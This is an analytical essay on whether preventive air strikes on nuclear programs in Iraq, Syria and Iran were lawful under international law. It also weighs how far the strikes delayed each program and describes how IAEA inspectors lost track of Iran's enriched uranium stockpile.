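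Many governments, including the American one, think a state may also strike first if an attack is imminent. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that supplied rebels in Canada. In 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the boat. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and said it had met it. Taken literally, the test would rule out nearly every air strike on a nuclear site, since governments plan these for months.

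Some government lawyers define imminence more loosely. In a 2012 proposal about terrorist groups, Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, said a state should consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether there will be another chance to stop it. Reed Rubinstein, the US State Department's legal adviser, cited him when discussing Iran in the department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), named after the American operation that began that February. Rubinstein argued that the last effective opportunity to defend people against an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran had the weapon.

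The *Caroline* test requires the enemy's attack to be imminent, but under Rubinstein's argument it is enough that the defender is about to lose its chance to prevent one, which may happen years earlier. This makes some sense for nuclear weapons, because a country that waits for the launch may not survive it. But the argument would also allow a state to bomb any rival that was about to finish an air defence system or move a factory underground. Iran could have used it to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona. Bethlehem's test is narrower because it also depends on how likely an attack is, which is usually the hardest thing to show about an unfinished nuclear program.

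A right of preventive self-defence would let a state use force even when no attack is imminent. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, wrote after Israel's attack in June 2025 that most international lawyers consider such a right "legally untenable", Middle East Eye reported. He called the attack "almost certainly illegal".

### Necessity and proportionality

Even when a state has a right of self-defence, its use of force must be necessary and proportionate to the threat. Force is necessary only if peaceful means have failed or are unavailable.

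In both of its letters to the Council about Iran, the United States said that it had exhausted peaceful measures. That claim is hard to reconcile with the timing of the attacks, which came while more talks were planned, though the talks might still have failed. In June 2025 Israel attacked two days before the next round. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, notes in Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that shortly before the February 2026 attack, the Omani mediators said technical discussions would continue the following week. Oman's foreign minister had also said that Iran had agreed never to have material for a bomb, according to Middle East Eye.

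Proportionality does not require a state to use the same amount of force as its attacker. The usual question is how much it needs to halt and repel the attack. Some lawyers also let it use enough to prevent further attacks, and Rubinstein takes this wider view. (The law of war has a separate rule of the same name, which forbids attacks that would do excessive harm to civilians compared with the military gain. It applies to both sides, whoever started the war.)

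The two American operations look different under this test. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025), the United States described a strike on three nuclear sites "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". In 2026 its declared aims also included destroying Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy. Destroying a navy is not necessary to stop enrichment, so a legal case for the 2026 operation has to rest on Iran's other military activities as well.

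Some critics of Israel's 2025 campaign argued that it could not be necessary or proportionate because it could not destroy the nuclear program. Cohen and Shany, in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, answer that the right to self-defence does not depend on the chance of success. Otherwise, they write, Poland would have had no right to resist Germany in 1939. Their argument holds for a country under invasion but is less convincing for a preventive strike, because a government can hardly call a strike necessary to prevent a bomb if it has no good reason to think the strike will do so.

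### The four attacks

Even the loosest reading of self-defence leaves a weak case for three of the four attacks.

| Attack | If self-defence requires an armed attack | If an imminent attack is enough | If a last chance to stop a grave threat is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | Unlawful. Iraq was not attacking Israel. | Unlawful. Israel itself expected Iraq to be capable of making a bomb only in the mid-1980s. | Weak case. Israel wanted to strike before the reactor held radioactive fuel, but it had no evidence of a planned attack and still had diplomatic options. |
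| Al Kibar, 2007 | Unlawful. Syria was not attacking Israel. | Unlawful. The reactor was not running, and the CIA had not found the other facilities needed for a bomb. | Weak case. The reactor was hidden and nearly ready, but the United States had a plan to expose it and demand its removal. |
| Iran, June 2025 | Probably unlawful. Iran had last fired missiles at Israel eight months earlier. | Probably unlawful. No public evidence showed that an attack was close. | Arguable. Iran had enough enriched uranium for about ten bombs and had attacked Israel in 2024, but it had not decided to build a bomb, as far as American intelligence knew, and talks were due in two days. |
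| Iran, February 2026 | Probably unlawful. The United States has identified no Iranian attack on it or Israel after the 2025 ceasefire. | Unlawful on the public evidence. The State Department does not rely on imminence. | Weak case. Inspectors could not see the bombed sites, but bombing had already damaged the program and talks were due to continue. |

In 1981, the United States said of the strike on Osirak that a state's military capacity to injure or even destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force". Finucane quotes this statement in Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”*. The 1981 position is difficult to reconcile with what the United States has argued about Iran since 2025.

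Anthony D'Amato, an American law professor, defended the Osirak raid without relying on self-defence. Article 2(4) bans force against the "territorial integrity or political independence" of a state, and D'Amato pointed out that Israel had taken no Iraqi land and left Iraq as independent as before. His reading is clever but poor, because the same sentence also bans force in any other manner inconsistent with the purposes of the UN. The Security Council quoted the whole sentence in Resolution 487 before condemning the raid.

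D'Amato (2010), in *Israel's Air Strike Against the Osiraq Reactor*, rejected one of the arguments for the raid. Stephen Solarz, a US congressman, had called the raid legitimate self-defence, arguing that if Iraq and Israel were at war, bombing a reactor was a normal part of fighting it. D'Amato replied that each outbreak of hostilities would be a separate breach of the peace, whether or not the two countries considered themselves at war. The same dispute arose again over Iran.

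The Lieber Institute's essay also argues that Israel faced an imminent attack in June 2025 and responded lawfully. *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (Lieber Institute, 2025), published on the same site, reaches the opposite conclusion. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, made the claim of imminence in a letter that Danon sent to the Council four days into the war (Danon, 2025, *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*). Sa'ar wrote that the threat was "existential and imminent" and that this was "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons. A last opportunity to act would not be enough to satisfy the *Caroline* test.

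Sa'ar also cited the IAEA Board's noncompliance finding of 12 June. The finding adds almost nothing to a claim of self-defence, because breaking a safeguards agreement is not an armed attack.

### Was there already a war with Iran?

Sa'ar never mentioned Article 51 in the letter, as a legal essay in Just Security pointed out, but he described Iran's missile attacks, its support for armed groups around Israel and an "ongoing armed conflict". This description points to the best legal argument for the June 2025 attack, which is that it was part of a conflict already under way.

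Cohen and Shany develop that argument in Just Security. They agree with Milanovic that preventive self-defence is unlawful, but they think Israel was escalating an existing war, for three reasons:

- Armed groups that Iran supports had been fighting Israel since October 2023.
- Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in April and October 2024, and Israel had struck back inside Iran.
- Iranian leaders kept threatening to attack again.

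In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state can be responsible for an armed group's attack if the state was substantially involved in it. Cohen and Shany think Iran's involvement may have been enough to meet this standard. They say Israel's use of force still had to be necessary and proportionate, but that Israel could act earlier against a growing threat than it could in peacetime, because otherwise a state at war would have to let its enemy escalate first.

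The main objection is that an armed conflict is not the same as an armed attack. The laws that protect soldiers and civilians apply as soon as states clash, and capturing a single soldier can be enough to trigger them. They apply to both sides, so they cannot be used to determine which side was entitled to use force. Finucane gives the example of Russia and Ukraine, whose conflict since 2014 did not make Russia's 2022 invasion lawful.

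It is also unclear whether Iran struck first. Its missile attack in April 2024 followed an Israeli strike that killed Iranian officers in Damascus. Iran presented its October attack as retaliation for Israeli killings of the leaders of Hamas and Hezbollah. Israel says the officers in Damascus were directing Hezbollah's war, so the answer depends partly on whether Iran is responsible for the armed groups' attacks.

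Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, argues in the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran* that Israel had no existing conflict to escalate when it attacked on 13 June, because an armed conflict requires an exchange of organized fighting and there was none at the time. Milanovic, replying to comments on his article, said that Israel's leaders had described their purpose as preventing a future nuclear attack, and that lawyers should therefore judge the operation on that basis.

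O'Connell's definition may be too strict, since wars can include months with little fighting. But Milanovic's point is hard to answer. If the armed attack was rocket fire by the Houthis and Hamas, which Cohen and Shany say was still almost daily, bombing centrifuges was poorly suited to stopping it. Cohen and Shany admit that proportionality is the more difficult question, and their case is weakest on it.

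The legal case for the American strikes on 22 June depended on Israel's. The United States told the Council that it had acted in collective self-defence, which allows a state to help another that is under attack. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) explains that if Israel had no right to attack Iran, the United States could not rely on collective self-defence. Iran called the American claim "legally unfounded" in a United Nations (2025) letter.

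In 2026 the United States relied on the same conflict but changed its argument. In the *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (United Nations, 2026), its ambassador, Michael Waltz, asked the Council to judge the "imminence, gravity and scope" of the threat in light of Iran's conduct since 1979. Six weeks later Rubinstein wrote that the United States did not rely on imminence, because the war had never stopped. Israel also claimed an ongoing conflict in March but kept its last-chance argument. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that Israel told the Council Iran's capabilities would soon have made effective defence impossible.

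Rubinstein's case is weaker than the one Cohen and Shany made for the June 2025 war. He wrote that no party had declared an end to hostilities after that war, but Trump had announced its "Official END" that June, and in October the State Department listed it among the wars he had ended. Rubinstein replied in effect that a ceasefire is not peace, since all sides kept preparing for more fighting. That may be enough to keep the laws of war in force, but it does not permit either side to start bombing again.

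Rubinstein also claimed that a state in an ongoing conflict need not reassess necessity and proportionality. The work of Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli expert on the law of war, supports this view. But Rubinstein relied mainly on a 2016 speech by one of his predecessors, Brian Egan, who had said only that a state need not show that a new attack is imminent before each action. Under the US government's legal framework from the same year, necessity and proportionality still apply when force affects the rights of other states.

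### Does a deadlocked Council restore the right to use force?

Defenders of self-help sometimes argue that states gave up force under the UN Charter in return for the Security Council's protection, so they recover their old freedom to use it when a veto prevents the Council from acting. Article 51 seems to offer some support, because it preserves self-defence "until" the Council has taken the necessary measures.

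The word "until" in Article 51 of the UN Charter only limits how long self-defence can last. A state under attack may keep defending itself while the Security Council deliberates, but the delay does not give a right of self-defence to a state that is not under attack. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar claim in 1949, after Britain swept mines from Albanian waters without permission. It held that such a right of intervention had no place in international law, "whatever be the present defects in international organization".

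The fullest answer on preventive force is in the 2004 report of a High-Level Panel that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan appointed after the invasion of Iraq. The panel accepted self-defence against an imminent attack. It said that a state worried about a more distant threat should take its evidence to the Security Council, which can authorize preventive force whenever it finds a threat to the peace. If the Council refuses, the panel argued, there will "by definition" be time to try persuasion, negotiation, deterrence and containment, and then to reconsider force.

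The panel considered unilateral preventive action too dangerous to world order: "Allowing one to so act is to allow all." It opposed rewriting or reinterpreting Article 51, and wanted states to reform the Security Council instead of looking for alternatives to it.

The panel was too confident that there would be time. A nuclear program can be years from producing a weapon but only weeks from the point at which bombing it becomes far more dangerous. Israel believed this about Osirak. A veto also doesn't show that the evidence was weak, since the target's ally can cast one for its own reasons. But the panel's warning against allowing everyone to act is sound even when time is short. Many governments fear a neighbour's weapons, and a rule that lets each of them judge its own case would make them all less safe.

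The four attacks are poor examples of a deadlocked Council because Israel and the United States did not ask it to authorize any of them. In June 2025 the IAEA Board, with American support, had deliberately held back its referral to the Council. The sanctions reimposed that September do not authorize force.

The panel also proposed five questions for the Council to ask before authorizing force:

1. Is the threat serious and clear enough to justify it?
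2. Is the main purpose to stop that threat?
3. Has every peaceful option been explored, with good reason to think it would fail?
4. Is this the minimum force necessary?
5. Is it likely to work, without making matters worse than doing nothing?

These are tests of legitimacy, and a strike could pass all five and still be unlawful. A government might instead admit that it broke the law and look for an excuse, but its options are limited under rules that the UN's International Law Commission drafted in 2001. A state can answer another's breach with countermeasures, but these cannot involve force. It can plead necessity for some violations, but not for breaking the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression.

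### Have muted reactions changed the law?

Customary law can change if states start behaving differently and others accept the new behaviour as lawful. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that silence can count as acceptance, but only if states were able to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Other governments' silence over Israel's 2007 strike on Syria hardly meets this test. Israel did not admit to the raid for more than ten years, let alone defend it as lawful, and Syria denied having a reactor, so other governments had no legal claim to accept or reject. Israel also never reported the strike to the Council, as Article 51 requires of a state acting in self-defence. The silence shows that few governments wanted a quarrel over the reactor, but not that they believed Israel had a right to bomb it.

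The reactions in 2025 are more worrying for supporters of the old rule. Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned Israel's attack, but France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Many legal experts saw the French and German statements as implicit support for an unlawful idea of self-defence, according to Prothom Alo's *Debate rages over legality of Israel's attack on Iran*. International law scholars signed a petition on Völkerrechtsblog against the attack and the erosion of the rules on the use of force.

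Still, saying that Israel may defend itself is different from saying that it may attack to prevent a future threat. Governments were also less accommodating in 2026. Finucane writes in Just Security that Spain, and at first the UK, restricted military cooperation with the United States to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal.

The attackers' letters are the best evidence that the rule has survived. In the Nicaragua case, the Court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent violation by appealing to the rule's exceptions. Israel told the Council that the threat was imminent, and the United States said it was fighting an existing war. Neither openly claimed a right to attack a country because it might become dangerous later. Just Security's *Operation Epic Fury* calls reports of the law's death "greatly exaggerated", though it counts the strikes among several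 recent challenges to the law, including the American seizure of Venezuela's president.

The greater danger is probably that governments will keep the rule but stretch its terms. If "imminent" comes to include any last good opportunity to strike, or an "ongoing conflict" can continue indefinitely after a ceasefire, the ban on preventive force will prevent few strikes. Courts are unlikely to stop this. Milanovic told Prothom Alo that most disputes over force never reach a court because they are "too political, or too large".

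### The rules on attacking nuclear facilities

Besides the general ban on force, there are rules specific to nuclear facilities. Iran invoked them on the first weekend of the 2025 war, when it accused Israel in a letter (United Nations, 2025) of breaching "the legal regime protecting peaceful nuclear installations", a phrase that makes the rules sound stronger than they are. The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025) reported that Iran also cited Resolution 487 after the American strikes.

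The IAEA's General Conference declared in a 1985 resolution that any armed attack on a nuclear facility devoted to peaceful purposes violates the principles of the UN Charter, international law and the agency's Statute. In a 1990 resolution it added that the Security Council would have to act immediately if anyone attacked a facility under safeguards. The conference reaffirmed its position in 2009.

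These resolutions express the members' views, but the General Conference has no power to bind them. An attacker can also argue that the resolutions do not apply by denying that the facility was peaceful. Sa'ar described Israel's targets in 2025 as parts of a nuclear weapons program. Iran could answer that most of them were under safeguards, a defence Syria did not have for its hidden reactor.

Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the conduct of war, creates binding duties for only some sites. Article 56 protects dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations". A party may not attack them, even when they are military targets, if an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that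 support.

The article would cover a working power plant such as Bushehr. It does not mention research reactors like Osirak or enrichment plants like Natanz and Fordow. Israel, the United States and Iran are not parties to the protocol in any case.

The ordinary laws of war still apply to the sites that Article 56 leaves out. An attacker may strike only military objectives, must take precautions to spare civilians and must not cause them excessive harm. O'Connell told the International Bar Association that these laws would also have prohibited the American attack on Iran's nuclear sites. The United States would reply that the sites were military objectives, which again depends largely on whether Iran was using them to build a weapon. The lawfulness of a strike also depends on what it could release. An enrichment plant poses less of a radiation risk than a running reactor, but the uranium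 hexafluoride inside it is toxic.

India and Pakistan signed a treaty in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the sites every January. The treaty covers enrichment plants and research reactors as well as power stations, and it does not require either country to decide whether the other's program is peaceful.

Iran sought a broader statement in September 2025. With China, Russia and a few other countries, it proposed a resolution to the IAEA's General Conference that condemned the June attacks and called on all states not to attack peaceful nuclear facilities. The United States lobbied against it. Western diplomats told the Associated Press that Washington had raised the possibility of cutting its funding for the agency if the resolution passed. Iran withdrew the draft just before the vote, and its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that several members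 had asked it to wait until the next year's conference. The resolution would have embarrassed Israel and the United States but given them no new legal duty.

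## Do strikes stop a nuclear program, and what do they do to inspections?

A strike on a nuclear site destroys equipment and may set the program back by years. It can also change how much the attacked country's leaders want a bomb and how much inspectors can see afterwards. Some of these effects can help the attacker while others harm it, so a raid that hits all its targets may still leave the attacker worse off.

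| | Equipment | Time lost | Will to build a bomb | Inspections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor destroyed; uranium fuel intact | Disputed; estimates run from nothing to 15 years | Grew sharply | Continued at declared sites while Iraq worked in secret elsewhere |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor destroyed; uranium intact | Syria never rebuilt | Unknown | One visit to the site in 2008, then no access to it or related places until 2024 |
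| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Known enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged; most of the 60% uranium probably intact | Months to a few years, by early estimates | Unknown | Only the Bushehr power plant by autumn 2026 |

In all three countries the bombs wrecked buildings and machinery, but most or all of the nuclear material seems to have survived.

### Iraq after Osirak

How much time Israel gained by bombing Osirak in 1981 depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter (2005) collected the estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*. The CIA expected about 1 kilogram a year, Iraqi scientists 2, the French 4 and the Israelis 8. At those rates, Iraq would have needed between one and eight years to make a significant quantity, assuming the production went undetected.

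Reiter thinks somebody would have noticed if Iraq had used the Osirak reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. Making enough for one bomb would have meant moving radioactive uranium rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times, in front of French technicians who filed daily reports. France could then have stopped supplying fuel. It also wanted to switch Iraq to a fuel enriched to only 7%, which would have been useless as bomb material. Reiter concludes that Israel's 1981 raid on the reactor did not substantially delay an Iraqi bomb and may have brought it closer.

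Reiter bases that last claim on Saddam Hussein's response. In September 1981, Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and told him to build a weapon in secret. Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion.

Those figures need some caution. They come from Jafar's memoir and a 2003 television interview with Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist. Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called Hamza a "professional liar", and David Albright, who had once written an article with Hamza, came to think he exaggerated. The years the $10 billion covers are also unclear. Bob Woodward put the staff at 5,000, according to +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*. Still, every source describes a very large expansion.

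Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, had better evidence, including interviews with several scientists from the program and material that only became available after the 2003 invasion of Iraq. She described Iraq's pursuit of a weapons capability before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized" (quoted by Iranians.global). The political push for a weapon had been "inconsistent at best", according to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*. In her account, the raid triggered a secret weapons program that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, after much waste, Iraq was close to being able to make a bomb.

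Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter disagree about Saddam's plans before Israel's raid on Osirak. Reiter writes that Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon in December 1979, but his source is Hamza's memoir. Braut-Hegghammer found that Iraq meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later got a larger, uninspected reactor. Her account is more believable, and it suggests that Israel had some reason to worry, since those skills would have been useful for a bomb, but not that a bomb was near.

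On 17 August 1981, ten weeks after Israel bombed Iraq's reactor, the US State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the raid had set the Iraqi program back "temporarily" but might have increased Iraq's interest in a weapon, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). The political scientist Richard Betts predicted the same year that the raid would make nuclear weapons more attractive across the Arab world. He later agreed with Reiter that it may have sped up Iraq's program, +972 Magazine reports.

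Defenders of the raid point out that Saddam never got a bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, claimed a delay of up to 15 years. *The Israel–Iran War*, from the BESA Center, an Israeli think tank, cites an estimate of only three to four years. Kenneth Pollack, who had worked on the US National Security Council, argued that the delay was just long enough to keep Saddam from having a bomb in the Iran–Iraq War or the 1991 Gulf War, after which he had no chance of getting one. Jeremy Tamsett made the most detailed case, arguing that losing Osirak forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which it had not mastered by 1991.

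Tamsett is right that enrichment was the harder route, and Braut-Hegghammer agrees. But his argument also requires Osirak to have been a fast way to a bomb. He assumed it could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, more than even Roger Richter, the former inspector, had told the Senate. And by 1991 Iraq still hadn't solved several weapon design problems, including the explosive lenses and the neutron source, that would have delayed a plutonium bomb too.

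Pollack's argument depends heavily on luck. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000 centrifuges. Jafar expected to have enough enriched uranium for a bomb by 1993 or 1994. After invading Kuwait, Iraq started a crash program to make a bomb sooner from the French fuel that had survived the Israeli raid. Iraq then lost the war, and the sanctions and inspections that followed kept it from restarting the program. If Saddam had stayed out of Kuwait, he might well have had a bomb by the mid-1990s, and few people would now call the raid a success.

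Saddam had other reasons besides the raid to want a weapon. Iraq had been considering one since 1971, and the Iranian revolution of 1979 increased its interest. But the expansion was closely tied to the raid, since Jafar returned three months after the bombing with orders to recover from it and build something to deter Israel.

Iraq also learned to use inspections as cover. Jafar persuaded Saddam to remain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty: "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Inspectors could then confirm that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq worked at sites they didn't know about. The KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse and disguise their factories. Braut-Hegghammer warns in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, that a strike can give the outside world a false sense of security in this way.

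### Why Syria did not rebuild

The raid on Syria's reactor at Al Kibar looks like a much clearer success. Syria never replaced the reactor, and *Why Israel’s security doctrine won’t help it achieve strategic stability* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025) counts the raid among the strikes that set back young nuclear programs.

A likely explanation, from Braut-Hegghammer's brief, is that a country in the early stages of a nuclear program has invested less in it and has fewer people whose careers depend on it, so it may decide that rebuilding is not worthwhile. It may also struggle to find a supplier. Syria had relied on North Korea, and after the United States published its photographs of the reactor in April 2008, intelligence agencies would have been looking for any second attempt. Assad also had good reason to expect Israel to bomb a replacement.

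Some of this resulted from the strike and some from the reactor's exposure afterward. The two effects are hard to separate because Israel bombed the reactor before anyone could try George W. Bush's proposal to expose it without a strike.

The uprising against Assad began in 2011. He spent most of the next thirteen years fighting a civil war, and for several of them he did not control the area around the site. He could hardly have built a reactor there, whatever Israel had done in 2007. The strike destroyed a nearly finished reactor and partly explains why Syria did not have one for the next three or four years, but the much longer delay has other causes.

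The raid also did not clearly change Assad's mind. He kept the uranium metal and the fuel rods hidden until he fell from power. He may have hoped to use them one day. He may also have kept them hidden because declaring the uranium would have meant admitting that the reactor was real.

### Sixteen attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann 2011) examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. It assesses peacetime raids separately from those during wars between states.

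The peacetime attacks caused delays, though the authors call the effect "rather modest". The wartime attacks were less successful because attackers often missed or did not know where the most important sites were. In 1991, for example, the US-led coalition bombed Iraq for weeks without knowing about some of its nuclear sites.

Sixteen attacks is a small sample, and some of them are not independent of each other. Iraq bombed the unfinished Bushehr plant repeatedly over four years, and different countries attacked Iraq's own program several times. Braut-Hegghammer counts only three cases in which an attacker struck a nuclear program and little else: the sabotage and bombing of a Norwegian heavy water plant in 1942–43, Osirak, and Al Kibar. With so few cases, the result depends a lot on how a researcher judges Osirak, and researchers disagree about it.

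Governments also don't choose their targets at random. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a related study by Fuhrmann and Kreps of strikes that states carried out or seriously considered, found that states were more likely to attack when they expected the other side to use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively. A government like that may be unusually determined to get a bomb, which would make strikes look less effective than they would be elsewhere. But attackers probably avoid sites they know they can't destroy, which would make strikes look more effective. The 16 cases can't show which bias is larger.

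The study found that the attacks that delayed a bomb came well before the threat was imminent. An attacker's case under international law is weakest at that stage. By the time the threat is close enough to support a claim of self-defence, the target has usually learned too much and built too many sites for a strike to achieve much.

Braut-Hegghammer similarly hypothesizes that the effect of a strike depends on how advanced the program is. A strike may persuade a beginner to give up. It could push a country partway to making its own bomb material in either direction, because the work becomes more expensive but the leaders have a new reason to want a deterrent. A strike may lead a country that can already make the material to build a bomb sooner. She gave Iran as her example of that danger in 2011, and Kreps and Fuhrmann wrote the same year that many of the conditions behind past successes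 were missing there.

### What the bombing did to Iran's program

Estimates of the damage to Iran range from total destruction to a brief interruption:

- Donald Trump, who had called the enrichment sites "obliterated" in June 2025, used the same word for the whole program that November.
- The BESA Center wrote that the strikes "effectively crippled" the program and severely damaged Fordow.
- EUISS's *Israel and Iran on the brink* (2025), from the European Union's security research institute, found severe damage and a temporary halt to enrichment.
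- Early intelligence reports put the delay at several months or, at best, a few years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2025 article.
- The Arms Control Association's *Israeli Strikes Risk Driving Iran Toward Nuclear Weapons* judged that Israel had moved Iran only slightly further from a bomb, and probably not for long. It wrote this before the American bombers hit Fordow.

The 2026 assessments are less precise about time. In February, as the second war began, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) argued that the 2025 campaign had already "largely neutralized" the program, so the attackers were hitting what was left of it and, increasingly, Iran's conventional forces. In November, Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that the 2025 campaign had destroyed or badly damaged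 every Iranian enrichment plant except the one at Isfahan, whose condition nobody outside Iran knew.

Most of these assessments can be true together because they measure different things. The known enrichment plants were destroyed or nearly destroyed, and Iranian officials said the country had stopped enriching. But damage to the plants is a poor guide to how soon Iran could have a bomb, which depends mostly on whether it still has its enriched uranium, some working centrifuges and people who know how to build a weapon.

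Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, thought it likely that the 60% uranium had survived, along with some centrifuges, possibly at a plant the IAEA had never visited. By the standard formula for enrichment work, a country with uranium at 60% has already done about 99% of the work needed to reach 90%, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. "Obliterated" may therefore be a fair description of Natanz but a poor guide to how long Iran would need to reach 90%.

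As of the end of 2026, there is no good estimate of how long the strikes have delayed Iran's nuclear program. Iran has not tested a weapon or visibly repaired the bombed sites, but it could be working in secret. The second war also came so soon after the first that predictions about the first cannot be tested.

Iran's intentions are even harder to judge. A Stimson Center essay separates two claims that the attackers had conflated: that bombing could deny Iran the means to build a bomb, and that a new government would no longer want one. The Arms Control Association predicted that the strikes would make a nuclear-armed Iran more likely, and Chatham House's *Israel’s strikes might accelerate Iran’s race towards nuclear weapons* gave a similar warning. The Iraqi case makes this prediction plausible. So far, though, there is no public evidence that Iran's leaders have ordered a bomb, and the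 inspectors best placed to notice early signs of one have been denied access to nearly every site.

### The missing uranium

No inspector has verified Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% since Israel first attacked. At 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for each significant quantity, the stockpile comes to a little over ten weapons:

440.9 × 0.60 ÷ 25 ≈ 10.6

Iran would lose some of the uranium-235 on the way to 90%, because enrichment always leaves a waste stream. Suppose it stopped when the waste was down to 20%. The stockpile would then yield about 252 kilograms at 90%:

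440.9 × (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20) ≈ 252

That material contains about 227 kilograms of uranium-235, or nine significant quantities, though ten is also a reasonable round figure. A significant quantity is a rough measure, and a bomb could need more or less depending on its design. Davenport notes that Iran could in theory use the 60% material without enriching it further, but the weapon would be large and unwieldy.

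Most of the uranium is probably at Isfahan. Murphy and Götz report that in March 2026 Grossi said the IAEA suspected a significant amount was in the tunnel complex there, which appears to have escaped destruction. In June he said the "widespread impression" was that the stockpile had not moved since before the 2025 war, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. That impression is a weak basis for an inventory, because satellites can photograph a tunnel entrance and the vehicles outside it but cannot count the containers inside.

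The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that IAEA guidelines call for inspectors to check material like this every month. By mid-November 2026, inspectors had not checked it for 17 months.

The gap in inspections will cause problems even if Iran reopens all its sites to inspectors tomorrow. Inspectors depend on "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and how much there is. They build it from regular measurements, seals and cameras, and each new check relies on the last one. When the record breaks, they have to find and measure all the material again and explain any difference from the last recorded amount.

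For Iran, a small difference would matter, because about 42 kilograms of the 60% uranium, less than a tenth of the stockpile, contains one significant quantity. If Iran presented inspectors with 400 kilograms and said that bombs had buried or scattered the rest, the inspectors would have to decide whether to believe it, and the missing uranium might be nearly enough for a weapon. The strikes have given Iran a believable excuse for a shortfall that it could not have explained before June 2025.

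Accounting for nuclear material was much easier after the Osirak raid. Iraq had little reason to hide its French-supplied fuel, because it wanted the world to think it had nothing else.

### How inspectors lost sight of Iran

The IAEA stopped its checks when the bombing started on 13 June 2025 and withdrew all its inspectors from Iran for their safety at the end of the month, according to its report of 13 November 2026 (GOV/2026/63), as published by Tabnak. Through the end of June 2025, the war was the direct cause of the halt in inspections.

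Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a July law. In November 2025, it told the agency that any cooperation depended on Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to an Associated Press report published by Castanet, *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*.

The Cairo agreement of 9 September 2025 was meant to reconcile the law with Iran's safeguards agreement. Iran would follow its new internal procedures, and technical experts from both sides would review how to inspect each site. The agreement did not change Iran's legal obligations, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*.

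Accounts differ on whether the agreement achieved anything. The Associated Press links it to inspectors' visits that autumn to Bushehr, the Tehran Research Reactor and three other sites in the capital. Davenport cites the IAEA's November 2025 report, which said Iran had taken no steps to carry out the agreement. Both are probably right, because Iran opened some undamaged sites but never let inspectors into the bombed ones, which were the main reason the agreement was needed.

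Iran's safeguards agreement also requires it to send the IAEA a special report on the location and condition of its nuclear material after an event such as an attack or an earthquake. The agency called this report "indispensable", but Iran did not provide it. Safety does not explain the refusal, because a written account would not have required visits to dangerous buildings. Iran could argue, however, that the report would have given its attackers a list of targets.

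The return of UN sanctions that September led Iran to stop carrying out the Cairo agreement well before formally ending it in November. Inspectors still had some access after that. The Los Angeles Times reported that by late February 2026 they had visited every undamaged facility at least once since the June war, except an unfinished power plant at Karun.

The war that began on 28 February ended most of the remaining inspections. The IAEA halted its work again, and this time it regained much less access. It repeatedly notified Iran of planned inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor and the Jabir ibn Hayyan laboratories, but Iran let no one in. Inspectors had visited the reactor only the previous autumn.

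By the autumn of 2026, Bushehr was the only facility still open to inspectors. In September and October they verified the nuclear material and the design of the reactor units there, and prepared to check spent fuel that Iran expects to move into dry storage in 2027. This work was routine and useful, but no one was worried about that power station.

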